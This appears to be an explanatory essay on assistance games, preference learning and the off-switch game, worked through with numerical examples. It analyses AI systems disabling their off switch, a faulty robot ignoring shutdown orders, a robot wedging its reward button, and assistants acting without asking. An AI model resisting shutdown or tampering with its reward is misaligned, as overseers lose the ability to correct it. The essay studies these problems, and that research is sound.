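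Waiting can also do damage. If the tree has a disease that will spread to the rest of the orchard, the gardener should fell it now when a year's delay would cause a loss of more than 2.6. In environmental policy, acting and waiting often both risk irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of fishing boats, which have few other uses. Restricting fishing may make the boats worthless, but leaving it unrestricted may lose the fish. The prospect of better evidence is then a reason to avoid both losses, so the choice requires an estimate of how large and how likely each one is.

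Expected evidence can even justify more irreversible action when the question is how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual preference for caution holds more widely than economists had thought, but fails for people who strongly dislike changes in their consumption over time. Suppose a mother has 200 to spend on herself this year or save for her two sons. Next year one son will need 80 and the other 20, but she doesn't yet know which. If she will have to divide the money without finding out, she must save 160 to be sure both have enough, leaving 40 to spend now. If they will tell her before she divides it, she needs to save only 100, so she can spend 100 now.

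## How can an agent learn preferences and serve them at the same time?

The gardener in the previous section could only wait for the owner to come home. Most assistants work near the people they serve and can pick up evidence about those people's preferences as they work. They have to decide when to seek more evidence and what to do in the meantime.

### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct way to find out what someone wants is to ask, but people find questions about their own utilities hard. Chajewska and colleagues note that different ways of asking give very different results for the same person. Answers are also least reliable near the point where the person is indifferent, which is where precision matters most.

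An agent can also learn preferences from behaviour. Suppose that before the owner went to sea, the gardener saw her carry her chair out of the pear tree's shade three mornings in a row. He thinks she would do this on 60% of mornings if she wants a sunny lawn and on 30% if she loves the tree. Each morning therefore doubles the odds that she wants sun, and three mornings raise them from 3:2 to 12:1. He is now 92% sure, which is above the 89% at which he should fell the tree without waiting for her answer. But this calculation assumes the mornings are independent, and if they all came in one cold week, he learns little more from three than from one.

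An agent can apply a correction to similar cases. If a gardener starts on the roses by the door and the owner takes away the shears, the gardener should stop and also leave the roses behind the house alone. Similarly, when someone switches off a robot, the robot learns something about what it was about to do. The next section discusses the consequences.

People also leave traces of their preferences in their surroundings. Rohin Shah studied this in his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, and explained it on the podcast TalkRL. A vase on a table is easy to knock over and very hard to mend. If it is still whole, somebody has probably taken care not to break it, so a robot that has never seen anyone near the vase should still avoid it. The robot can draw this conclusion only if it knows that broken vases stay broken.

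This kind of inference learns preferences from what people do, which may differ from what they say they want. Shah expects that a robot observing how food moves around the world would conclude that Western countries care a lot about feeding their own citizens and a little about feeding everyone else. He grants that this may not be what we wanted the robot to learn, but thinks it is a fair reading of those countries' actions.

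The reward signal in reinforcement learning is also evidence of what a person values, not the value itself. The evidence can be poor because, as Russell notes, people often can't accurately score how good something was. The machine can also interfere with the signal, because the person and the button she presses to give rewards are both part of the environment. The standard theory assumes that the signal comes from outside it.

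Suppose an owner presses a button marked "good" after 90% of good jobs and 20% of bad ones. If her robot thinks a job was equally likely to be good or bad, a press raises the probability that it was good to 82%. If the robot wedges the button down, the button will be down after either kind of job, so the probability stays at 50%. Russell adds that the robot also wouldn't gain by making its owner easier to please, as long as its task is to serve her original preferences.

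To learn from any of these kinds of evidence, an agent needs a model of how likely the evidence is under each candidate preference. The gardener's 60% and 30% are such a model, and if they are wrong, his 92% is wrong too.

### What one question is worth

Suppose a program is booking a flight for a stranger. A direct flight costs $120 more than one with a stopover. The traveller would pay some unknown amount to avoid the stopover, and the program treats every amount from $0 to $200 as equally likely. The average is $100, which is less than $120, so without further evidence the program should book the flight with the stopover.

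The program could first ask whether she would pay $120 to avoid the stopover. There is a 40% chance she says yes. In that case, avoiding the stopover is worth between $120 and $200 to her, or $160 on average, so the direct flight leaves her $40 better off on average. If she says no, the program books the stopover as before. The question is therefore worth 0.4 × 40 = $16. If answering is a nuisance she would pay $5 to avoid, the net value is $11 and the program should ask.

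Other questions would be worth less. Asking whether she would pay $100 splits the possibilities in half but is worth only 0.5 × (150 − 120) = $15. Asking about $160 is worth $12, and asking about $40 is worth nothing, because the program would not book the direct flight after either answer. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable cut-off always lies at a point where two plans are equally good, which here is $120, so their algorithm has to compare only a limited number of questions even though it could ask about any amount on a continuous scale.

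The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find the best plan for the average utilities under the current probabilities.
2. Estimate how much the person would lose on average if the program stopped there, compared with the best plan for her true utilities. If this expected loss is below a set threshold, recommend the plan and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the probabilities using the answer, and start again.

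In the flight example, the program stops after one answer. That answer doesn't settle whether the traveller would pay $130 or $190, but the direct flight is right in both cases. In a standard interview, the interviewer keeps asking about one outcome until they find the point of indifference, then moves on to the next. The prenatal testing problem from the first section has more than 70 possible outcomes, so this kind of interview would exhaust the patient. The algorithm can switch outcomes after every answer and ignore those that don't affect the choice.

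*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to learning systems that get feedback from people. Its method picks the questions that help most in finding a good policy, whereas earlier methods often tried to learn the whole reward function equally well. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh have a robot ask questions while it works. The robot asks a person to choose between two actions, and it uses the expected value of her answer to decide both when to ask and what to ask.

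People also make mistakes. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. There is then a 36% chance that she correctly says yes, which gains her an average of $40, and a 6% chance that she says yes by mistake, which loses her an average of $60. The value of the question falls from $16 to 0.36 × 40 − 0.06 × 60 = $10.80, or $5.80 after subtracting $5 for the nuisance.

### Planning several questions

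Choosing the best single question at each step can fail when no single answer would change the decision. For the durian customer in an earlier section, one friend's opinion was worth nothing, but two together were worth about $0.94. If each opinion costs $0.30, someone who considers only the value of the next question will never ask.

Boutilier avoids this by treating the whole conversation as a POMDP. Let P be the current probabilities over the user's utility functions, P_r the probabilities after answer r, and c(q) the cost of question q. The value of being in state P is

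V(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }.

The first term inside the braces is the expected utility of making the best decision d now. The second is the value of asking the best question and then continuing optimally, which may mean asking another. The value of a question therefore includes the value of later questions.

The durian customer's best plan is to ask one friend, then ask the other only if the first dislikes durian, which happens half the time. If the first friend likes it, a second opinion couldn't change her mind. She therefore asks for 1.5 opinions on average, which costs $0.45 at $0.30 each. The plan gains her $0.94 on average before that cost, for a net value of about $0.49 (with no discounting). It is worth following as long as an opinion costs less than about $0.63.

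A program can work out such a plan in advance for every state of belief, so the user doesn't have to wait while it computes. But there are infinitely many states of belief. Boutilier represents each one as a mixture of simple distributions. When answers are noisy, the number of distributions in the mixture doubles with every reply, so a single distribution becomes 1,024 after ten replies. He therefore merges distributions from time to time and approximates the value function.

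### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Boutilier's program stops after one decision, but a household robot has to keep working while it learns. Shah traces the usual model of this to *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014) by Alan Fern and colleagues, which treats the person as part of the assistant's environment. If she follows a fixed rule for pursuing each goal, the assistant faces the kind of POMDP described earlier, with her goal as the hidden variable and her actions as the signals.

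Suppose a robot is in the kitchen with Alice, who is equally likely to be making a pie or a soup. Fetching the mixing bowl would save her 2 minutes if she is making a pie, but the bowl would get in her way and delay her by 3 minutes if she is making soup. Fetching it is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 minutes, so the robot should load the dishwasher instead, which helps in either case. Then Alice takes out the flour. She would do this next with 80% probability if she were making a pie and 20% if she were making soup, so the robot is now 80% sure she is making a pie. Fetching the bowl is now worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 minute, so the robot should fetch it.

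The robot didn't ask Alice anything, and she didn't do anything for its benefit.

### Why the person has reason to teach

Alice would often do better to help the robot understand her. Russell points out that someone who makes her morning coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot silently watches may be a poor teacher. She could instead explain the steps, show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee and let it try, even if the first cups are undrinkable. The lesson would waste her time if she lived alone, but if it takes 6 minutes and the robot then saves her 1 minute every morning, she recovers that time within a week.

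Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016, under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", to model a robot that learns a person's preferences while serving them. An assistance game has states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities, a list of candidate preferences θ, a prior over them and a discount factor. Both players share the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but only the person knows θ. In the usual turn-taking version, the person acts at each step, the robot sees her action and updates its probabilities for θ, and then the robot acts. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

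The person's behaviour is part of the solution here, whereas Fern's model takes it as an input. She can choose an action because of what the robot will infer from it, and the robot can interpret the action accordingly. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that solutions in which the person teaches can be much more efficient than having the robot imitate someone who acts as if alone.

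CHAI (2020), the Berkeley research centre where much of this work took place, describes the assistance game as one formal instance of Russell's more general proposal that a machine should receive information about preferences while it is running.

### Learning first or learning while acting

A simpler design would first learn what people want and then do it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a "very naive" plan that researchers once discussed, which was to infer a reward function from a large database of human behaviour and then train an AI to maximise it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares designs of this kind with assistance.

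A reward learner, in their terms, has two separate modules. The learning module interacts with the person and produces probabilities over reward functions. The acting module then maximises the expected reward under those probabilities. An assistant does both jobs with a single policy, so its plans can depend on what it expects to learn later.

In the main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three pies have the same crust. The robot should make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie.

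Suppose the right pie is worth 10 to Alice and a wrong one is worth nothing. The crust takes an hour, the filling and baking together take another, and each hour she waits after coming home subtracts 2 from the total.

| Plan | Chance of the right pie | Hours Alice waits | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake now | 1/3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Ask when she comes home, then start | 1 | 2 | 6 |
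| Make the crust, ask, then finish | 1 | 1 | 8 |

A reward learner can follow either of the first two plans, depending on when the learning stops. It can't follow the third, which needs an action, then a question, then an action that depends on the answer. Alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem. The acting module still plans as if it will never learn anything more, so it has no reason to leave the pie unfinished.

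Combining the modules also affects which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a new household robot that asks Alice when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers would tell the robot something about her reward function. But only a system that also predicts what it is going to do can tell that the answer about aliens will probably never affect its actions, and that it can wait to ask until they arrive.

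An assistant can also learn from behaviour and help within the same task, as the robot did when Alice took out the flour. A reward learner would have to watch her bake a whole pie before it could help with the next one.

Assistance does no better than reward learning when all the communication happens before any of the acting, because the two designs are then equivalent. Shah also distinguishes how a system behaves from how its makers train it. Training on human feedback can produce a system that behaves like either a reward learner or an assistant, so the training method alone doesn't determine which one a product is.

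### Why exact planning is hard

An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every preference the person might have, update those probabilities after each of her actions, and plan for every set of probabilities that might result. If the person and the assistant each have five possible actions at each step, there are 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible ten-step sequences.

Teaching makes the problem harder. The meaning of an action depends on what the person would have done if she had wanted something else, so the robot has to consider her whole policy to interpret any one action. Even in a single round with ten candidate preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ policies for the person and 5⁵ for the robot, or about 30 billion pairs to compare.

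Researchers have tried to get around this by approximating, by settling for a fraction of the best possible result, and by looking for special cases that are easy to solve.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *AssistanceZero*. They tested it in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build something without knowing what it should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for a program to list and give each a probability. They extended AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. In their version, a neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, so the search can compare possible actions while the goal is still uncertain.

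The resulting assistant did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without such a search. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this approach with autocomplete tools, which predict the user's next action, whereas a good assistant should complement that action. For example, a second builder helps more by working on the opposite wall than by reaching for the same brick. The result shows that planning under uncertainty about goals can work at a large scale, but there is no guarantee of how close the assistant is to the best possible one.

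### Guarantees for repeated games

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for a simpler problem. The game lasts many rounds, and the person's preference may differ in each. She sees her preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and replies, and both receive the reward. They start without a shared language and must develop one as they play.

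Their main idea resembles Kreps's menus. Any fixed policy for the assistant gives the person a menu of pairs, each consisting of something she can do and the reply it will get. She picks the best pair for her current preference, so the policy is worth

V_θ(S) = max_{(a_H, a_R) in S} r(a_H, a_R; θ),

where S is the menu and r the reward. Adding a pair to a long menu never helps more than adding it to a shorter one contained in it. This property, called submodularity, makes it possible to find fairly good menus quickly.

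Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons, and its owner has six equally common moods. Tea suits moods 1 to 3, coffee suits 4 to 6, and cocoa suits 2 to 5. Someone who chose one drink at a time would start with cocoa, which suits the most moods, and then add tea or coffee to cover five of the six. Tea and coffee together would cover all six. The best choice is easy to find with three drinks and two buttons, but hard to find with thousands of drinks and dozens of buttons. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reward, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

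Their algorithms achieve this fraction in the long run. The regret is 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus what the players actually earned. Over T rounds, it grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new policy for the assistant, the regret grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate.

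These bounds describe growth rates, and the constants matter in practice. If each player has five actions and the unstated constant in the bound is 1, the guarantee without a code becomes useful only after about two trillion rounds. With a code, it takes a few hundred million. These are worst-case figures, and real learning might be much faster.

The assumptions are also demanding. The person must follow a particular algorithm that works out what a single planner controlling both players would do, then plays her half of that plan. She must rarely change her habits, and the assistant must adapt quickly when she does. The assistant must also see the exact reward after every round, a kind of access that Russell argues no real machine has.

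The guarantee allows preferences to change between rounds, but not in response to what the players have done. If they do respond, learning can fail completely. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has only two signals, and the assistant scores a point for guessing her preference. The best fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would succeed at least two thirds of the time. But suppose the preferences are set by an adversary, rather than by the person herself, who knows how both players have behaved. The adversary can always pick a preference that the players will get wrong at least half the time, because they can't secretly change their code together. They therefore lose at least one sixth of a point per round compared with the best fixed code, however long they play. Real preferences are unlikely to change in such a damaging way, but they may well depend on what an assistant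 does, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

### One round of teaching

Some games are easy because a single action can reveal everything the person wants. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. They have stacked two, and each will place one more. The person wants either a wide shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one block at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

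Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure that she wants the wide shape, and she places her block at the side. A "literal" robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always start at the side. Someone who wanted the tall one could start in either place, so she would start at the side half the time. If b is the prior probability of the wide shape, the posterior is

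b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b),

which is one third when b is 20%. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. So whenever b is below one third, she can't get the wide shape whatever she does, and being more careful or rational doesn't help her.

A "pragmatic" robot instead imagines a person who is trying to teach a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose each correct block scores +1, each wrong one scores −1, and the literal robot errs at a moderate rate. Someone who wants the tall shape expects a total of about 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side, so she should start on top, which leaves no doubt about what she wants. Someone who wants the wide shape expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so she should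 start at the side. The pragmatic robot concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape and places its own block there too, and they finish the shape she wanted.

The literal robot's imagined mistakes are essential. If it never made any, someone who wanted the tall shape would get 2 either way, and the pragmatic robot would learn nothing new from her choice.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning solves the whole game if every goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. The calculation is then about as fast as planning for a person whose goal the robot already knows. They tested the method only on the block example, and they leave games in which one action fits several goals for later work.

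The method also depends on the person actually teaching. With the 20% prior, a literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. A pragmatic robot is always right if the person teaches. But if she acts as though alone, she will start the tall shape at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will misread her when she does, so it will be right only 60% of the time overall. In this example, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of its users teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of worry that a pragmatic robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That is true here for someone who wants the wide shape, but it doesn't help someone who wants the tall one and doesn't know that the order matters.

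### People who are still learning what they like

So far, we have assumed that the person being helped knows what she wants. The diner and the durian customer didn't, so an assistant serving them would have to learn their preferences from people who were still working out what they liked.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies this question with a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. At each step, the person indicates which option she wants, and the robot decides which one she gets. She then sees the reward, but the robot sees only her choices. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes this as probably the simplest assistance game in which the person is still learning her own rewards.

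Suppose Alice has two cafés near her new office. She would enjoy 80% of her lunches at the first and 60% at the second, but she doesn't know this. She tries each once and then sticks with whichever was better. There is a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance that she dislikes her lunch at the first café and enjoys the one at the second, in which case she keeps going to the second. If a robot assumed she knew her own taste, it would treat a hundred lunches at the second café as overwhelming evidence that she prefers it. If it instead took into account how she was learning, it would notice that she had tried the first café only once and send her back there a few more times.

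In simulations of the bandit problem, averaged over 100,000 runs, robots with the correct model of how the person learned helped most kinds of learner. Robots that assumed the person already knew her preferences and made only random mistakes sometimes left her worse off than she would have been without help.

People who learn well on their own aren't necessarily the easiest to help. Alice might do better with a robot's help if she returned to a café whenever she had liked her last lunch there and switched whenever she hadn't. This would be a poor strategy on her own, because she would leave the better café after every bad meal. But the robot could infer from each choice whether she had enjoyed the previous lunch, keep count, and steer her to the better café.

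Hadfield-Menell takes this further by letting the person use her choices only as a code. For example, Alice could name the first café to mean "I liked that" and the second to mean "I didn't", and let the robot decide where she eats. They can then learn as fast as anyone could who saw the rewards directly. But if the robot read the code backwards, it would send her to the worse café, and her complaints would make it more confident that it was right.

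## Why would a machine unsure of a person's preferences let that person overrule it?

A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen. It therefore does better if it first disables its off switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a robot has the same incentive when it serves a person but is unsure what she wants. They found that it has a reason to let her decide whether to switch it off, as long as she makes that decision well enough.

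### The off-switch game

In their model, the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that is worth u to a person. She knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. The result is worth u.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth u, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

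The robot's payoff is the same as hers, so this is an assistance game with a single round.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead if u is positive and stops it if u is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0). Since max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

Waiting is strictly better than both acting and switching off if u could be either positive or negative. Write G for E[max(u, 0)], the expected gain from cases where the action is good, and L for E[max(−u, 0)], the expected loss from cases where it is bad. Waiting is worth G, acting is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0, so waiting beats acting by L and switching off by G. Both G and L are above zero when u could have either sign.

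This is the value-of-information theorem in another form, because the person's decision tells the robot whether u is positive.

Russell illustrates the game with a robot, Robbie, that is arranging a trip for a woman, Harriet. Robbie has found an expensive hotel and thinks that booking it could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will approve the booking in the 60% of cases where its value is positive. The average value in those cases is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the other 40% of cases, where she avoids an average loss of 20.

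### How the incentive disappears

If Robbie's designer replaces the uncertain value with its average, Robbie will treat the booking as worth exactly 10 and have no reason to ask Harriet, just as the cake buyer who planned with the average objective had no reason to ask. If there were any chance of Harriet refusing by mistake, Robbie should book without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is optimal for a robot certain of u only if the person is rational.

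The incentive also disappears if Robbie remains uncertain but treats Harriet's decision as random. Robbie might correctly predict that she will refuse 40% of the time, but assume that a refusal, like a power cut, is as likely to stop a good booking as a bad one. It would then estimate the value of asking as only 0.6 × 10 = 6. This estimate omits the covariance from the earlier section on evidence, which is 12 here and is positive because Harriet approves the bookings that are worth more to her.

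Robbie might also be able to find out what she wants without asking her. If it could learn the exact value by reading her diary, it could make the right decision itself and get 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot in this position might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide. A later section discusses machines that have already learned all they can.

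### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that driving on is worth 10 and a 1% chance that the car has a fault, which makes driving on worth −100. Stopping is worth 0. Driving on is then worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 on average. A passenger who switched the car off only when it had a fault would raise this to 9.9, while a toddler who pressed the switch at random half the time would lower it to 4.45.

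Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for people who make mistakes. If a person refuses good actions with probability x and approves bad ones with probability y, waiting is worth

(1 − x)G − yL.

When both probabilities equal ε and acting is better than switching off, the robot should wait if ε is below L/(G + L). This limit is 1/10.9, or about 9%, for the car and 8/26, or about 31%, for the hotel. The next table shows how the limit changes with Robbie's uncertainty if the average value stays at 10.

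| Possible values of the booking | Book at once | Ask a rational person | Highest error rate at which asking still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −90 to 110 | 10 | 30.25 | 40% |

The more uncertain Robbie is, the more mistakes Harriet can make before Robbie should stop asking her.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game further, as a step toward games with several agents. It represents the robot's belief as the probability that the action is better than switching off, and the person's reliability as the probability that she acts rationally. If all mistakes were equally bad, Robbie should ask Harriet whenever she was right more than 60% of the time. With the actual range of values, he should ask only if she is right more than 69% of the time, because refusing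 a good booking loses more on average than accepting a bad one.

The formula from Wängberg and colleagues is exact only if errors are equally likely at high and low stakes. People probably make more mistakes in close cases. Suppose Harriet is always wrong about bookings worth between −10 and 10, and always right about the rest. She is wrong 20% of the time, but asking her is still worth 17. If she were wrong 20% of the time regardless of the stakes, asking her would be worth only 12.8.

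Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this in their own formula, which applies when the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(u) be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead with an action worth u, and π′(u) the slope of that function. Waiting is worth the average of uπ(u), which for a bell curve equals μE[π(u)] + σ²E[π′(u)]. Without the person, the robot would act if μ is positive and switch itself off if μ is negative. Waiting beats the better of those options by

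Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The term σ² E[π′(u)] is what it expects to gain because she is more likely to approve better actions.

Suppose μ is 10, σ is 30, and the person's error in judging u is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40. The gain is then about 7.0 and the loss about 4.2, so the robot should wait. If σ were only 5, the gain would be 0.2 and the loss 4.0, so the robot should act without her.

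Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy signal of the person's preference. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. When it was more uncertain than that, it had a stronger incentive to wait but made worse use of the signal. The loss was greater when the robot had several actions to choose from, since a robot that ignores what it knows about Harriet will often ask her about the wrong hotel.

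### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot may do better by not waiting for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1 or version 2, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

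| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should approve only on version 2, because the code's average value is −1 on version 1 and +2 on version 2. The average result is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. She again approves only on version 2, and the average result rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

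If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision in every case, and the result would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best policies if the person knows everything the assistant knows or the assistant can tell her everything it has seen. The assistant never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows.

One might expect an assistant to wait more often as the person learns more, but the opposite can happen. In another version of the example, her system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely:

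| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| System 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| System 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the result is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, and the result is worth 4/3. She then knows that any code she is asked about is code B, so she can refuse it on system 1.0 and approve it on the others. If the assistant asked about both, she wouldn't know which code she was approving, and the result would be worth only 7/6.

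Giving the person or the machine more information never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but it can lower their actual result if the person ignores what she could learn from being asked.

By the payoffs in these tables, the person is better off when the assistant sometimes acts alone. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. For instance, she might want to stay in control even when this makes mistakes more likely.

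### When the machine's model is wrong

An off switch is most useful when something else has gone wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the off-switch theorem gives little protection in such cases, because it assumes the robot has the right model of what the person might want.

In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The hidden parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the person knows which it is. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person tells it and ignores an order to shut down before the harm occurs. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case she loses 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5. The person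 can never gain more than 2, so she would do better not to use the robot.

The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would make it obey.

If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it starts the risky one. She then gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. However, this fails if the robot can find a course of action during which nobody can give the order. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working robot shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expected to lose by shutting down would make it indifferent, so the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch would change its choice. Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough to verify, which should work even if the rest of the system contains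 errors.

Carey says a wrong prior could cause the same problem. Suppose Robbie thinks the hotel booking is worth between 0 and 60 when it could be worth as little as −40. Robbie is uncertain about the value but sure that it isn't negative, so it would treat any refusal as a mistake. A designer could try to avoid this by giving every possible preference some probability. Carey replies that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations, which may contain errors.

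### Learning from choices, and options nobody can rank

The original game doesn't explain where the robot's beliefs come from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a first step in which the person sends the robot a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility function from these choices and finds a new recipe. It then uses that recipe, keeps her old one or lets her decide.

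The results match those of the original game, in which a robot certain of a person's utility should never defer to her if she sometimes makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a robot that used only a single best estimate never deferred. This follows from the theorem, so it isn't independent evidence, but it shows that the problem affects a common type of machine learning model. An ordinary neural network that predicts how much someone will like something gives one number, with no indication of how wrong it might be.

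Benavoli and colleagues also consider the case where answering a question takes up some of Harriet's time. Robbie should then ask about the hotel only if that time is worth less than 8 to her. A robot with no uncertainty would never ask, even if Harriet were perfectly rational. They conclude that people who want to keep control shouldn't penalise a machine for asking.

Wängberg and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes as someone trying to minimise her own utility. One objection is that this is unrealistic, but the formula still works when there are only two options, because the wrong option is then also the worst one.

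A person may also be unable to rank two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who care about several things without a fixed way to weigh them. Suppose Harriet gives a hotel near her meeting 8 for convenience and 2 for price, and a distant hotel 3 for convenience and 8 for price. If she has to choose, she will prefer the near hotel when convenience gets more than about 55% of the weight. Her choice may change from day to day as that weight varies. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will interpret these changes as unreliability and have less reason to defer to her.

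Their solution is to let Harriet say that neither hotel is better. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning no alternative is better in every respect. This is weaker than the original theorem because it allows the robot to ask but gives it no positive reason to. For example, if Harriet keeps the distant hotel unless the near one is better in both respects, booking the near one without asking isn't dominated either, since it is more convenient.

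The same paper replies to several other criticisms of the off-switch game. Approximate methods give the robot a reason to defer even when updating probabilities exactly is intractable, as it often is. A person has no reason to lie to a robot that is trying to serve her, at least if nobody else is involved. Benavoli and colleagues accept that private information of the kind Garber and colleagues describe undermines the guarantee, and leave that problem to future work. They also accept that a machine might not update on what people tell it, or might avoid hearing it. The next section discusses both possibilities.

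### Is uncertainty the only reason to defer?

Russell and Norvig state in the first chapter of their textbook that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. They prove this for the hotel example in a later chapter.

Even there, uncertainty isn't always enough. The textbook's proof shows that if the booking can't be worth less than 0, Robbie gains nothing by asking. The car may also have good reason not to ask the toddler, even if it is unsure what is best.

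Uncertainty about the objective isn't always necessary for deference either. Robbie might know exactly how Harriet weighs price against comfort but still have reason to defer to her because he doesn't know whether her meeting has been cancelled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the person may know facts the robot lacks. A designer could also reward a robot for being switched off, which would work even if the robot were certain about everything. Wängberg and colleagues list this among other ways to make a robot accept shutdown. The robot could also be indifferent to whether anyone switches it off, or unable to learn that anyone might.

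The "if and only if" therefore holds for one particular incentive. The person must be rational, know everything the robot knows and not care about the switch itself, and the robot must be unsure whether the action is good or bad.

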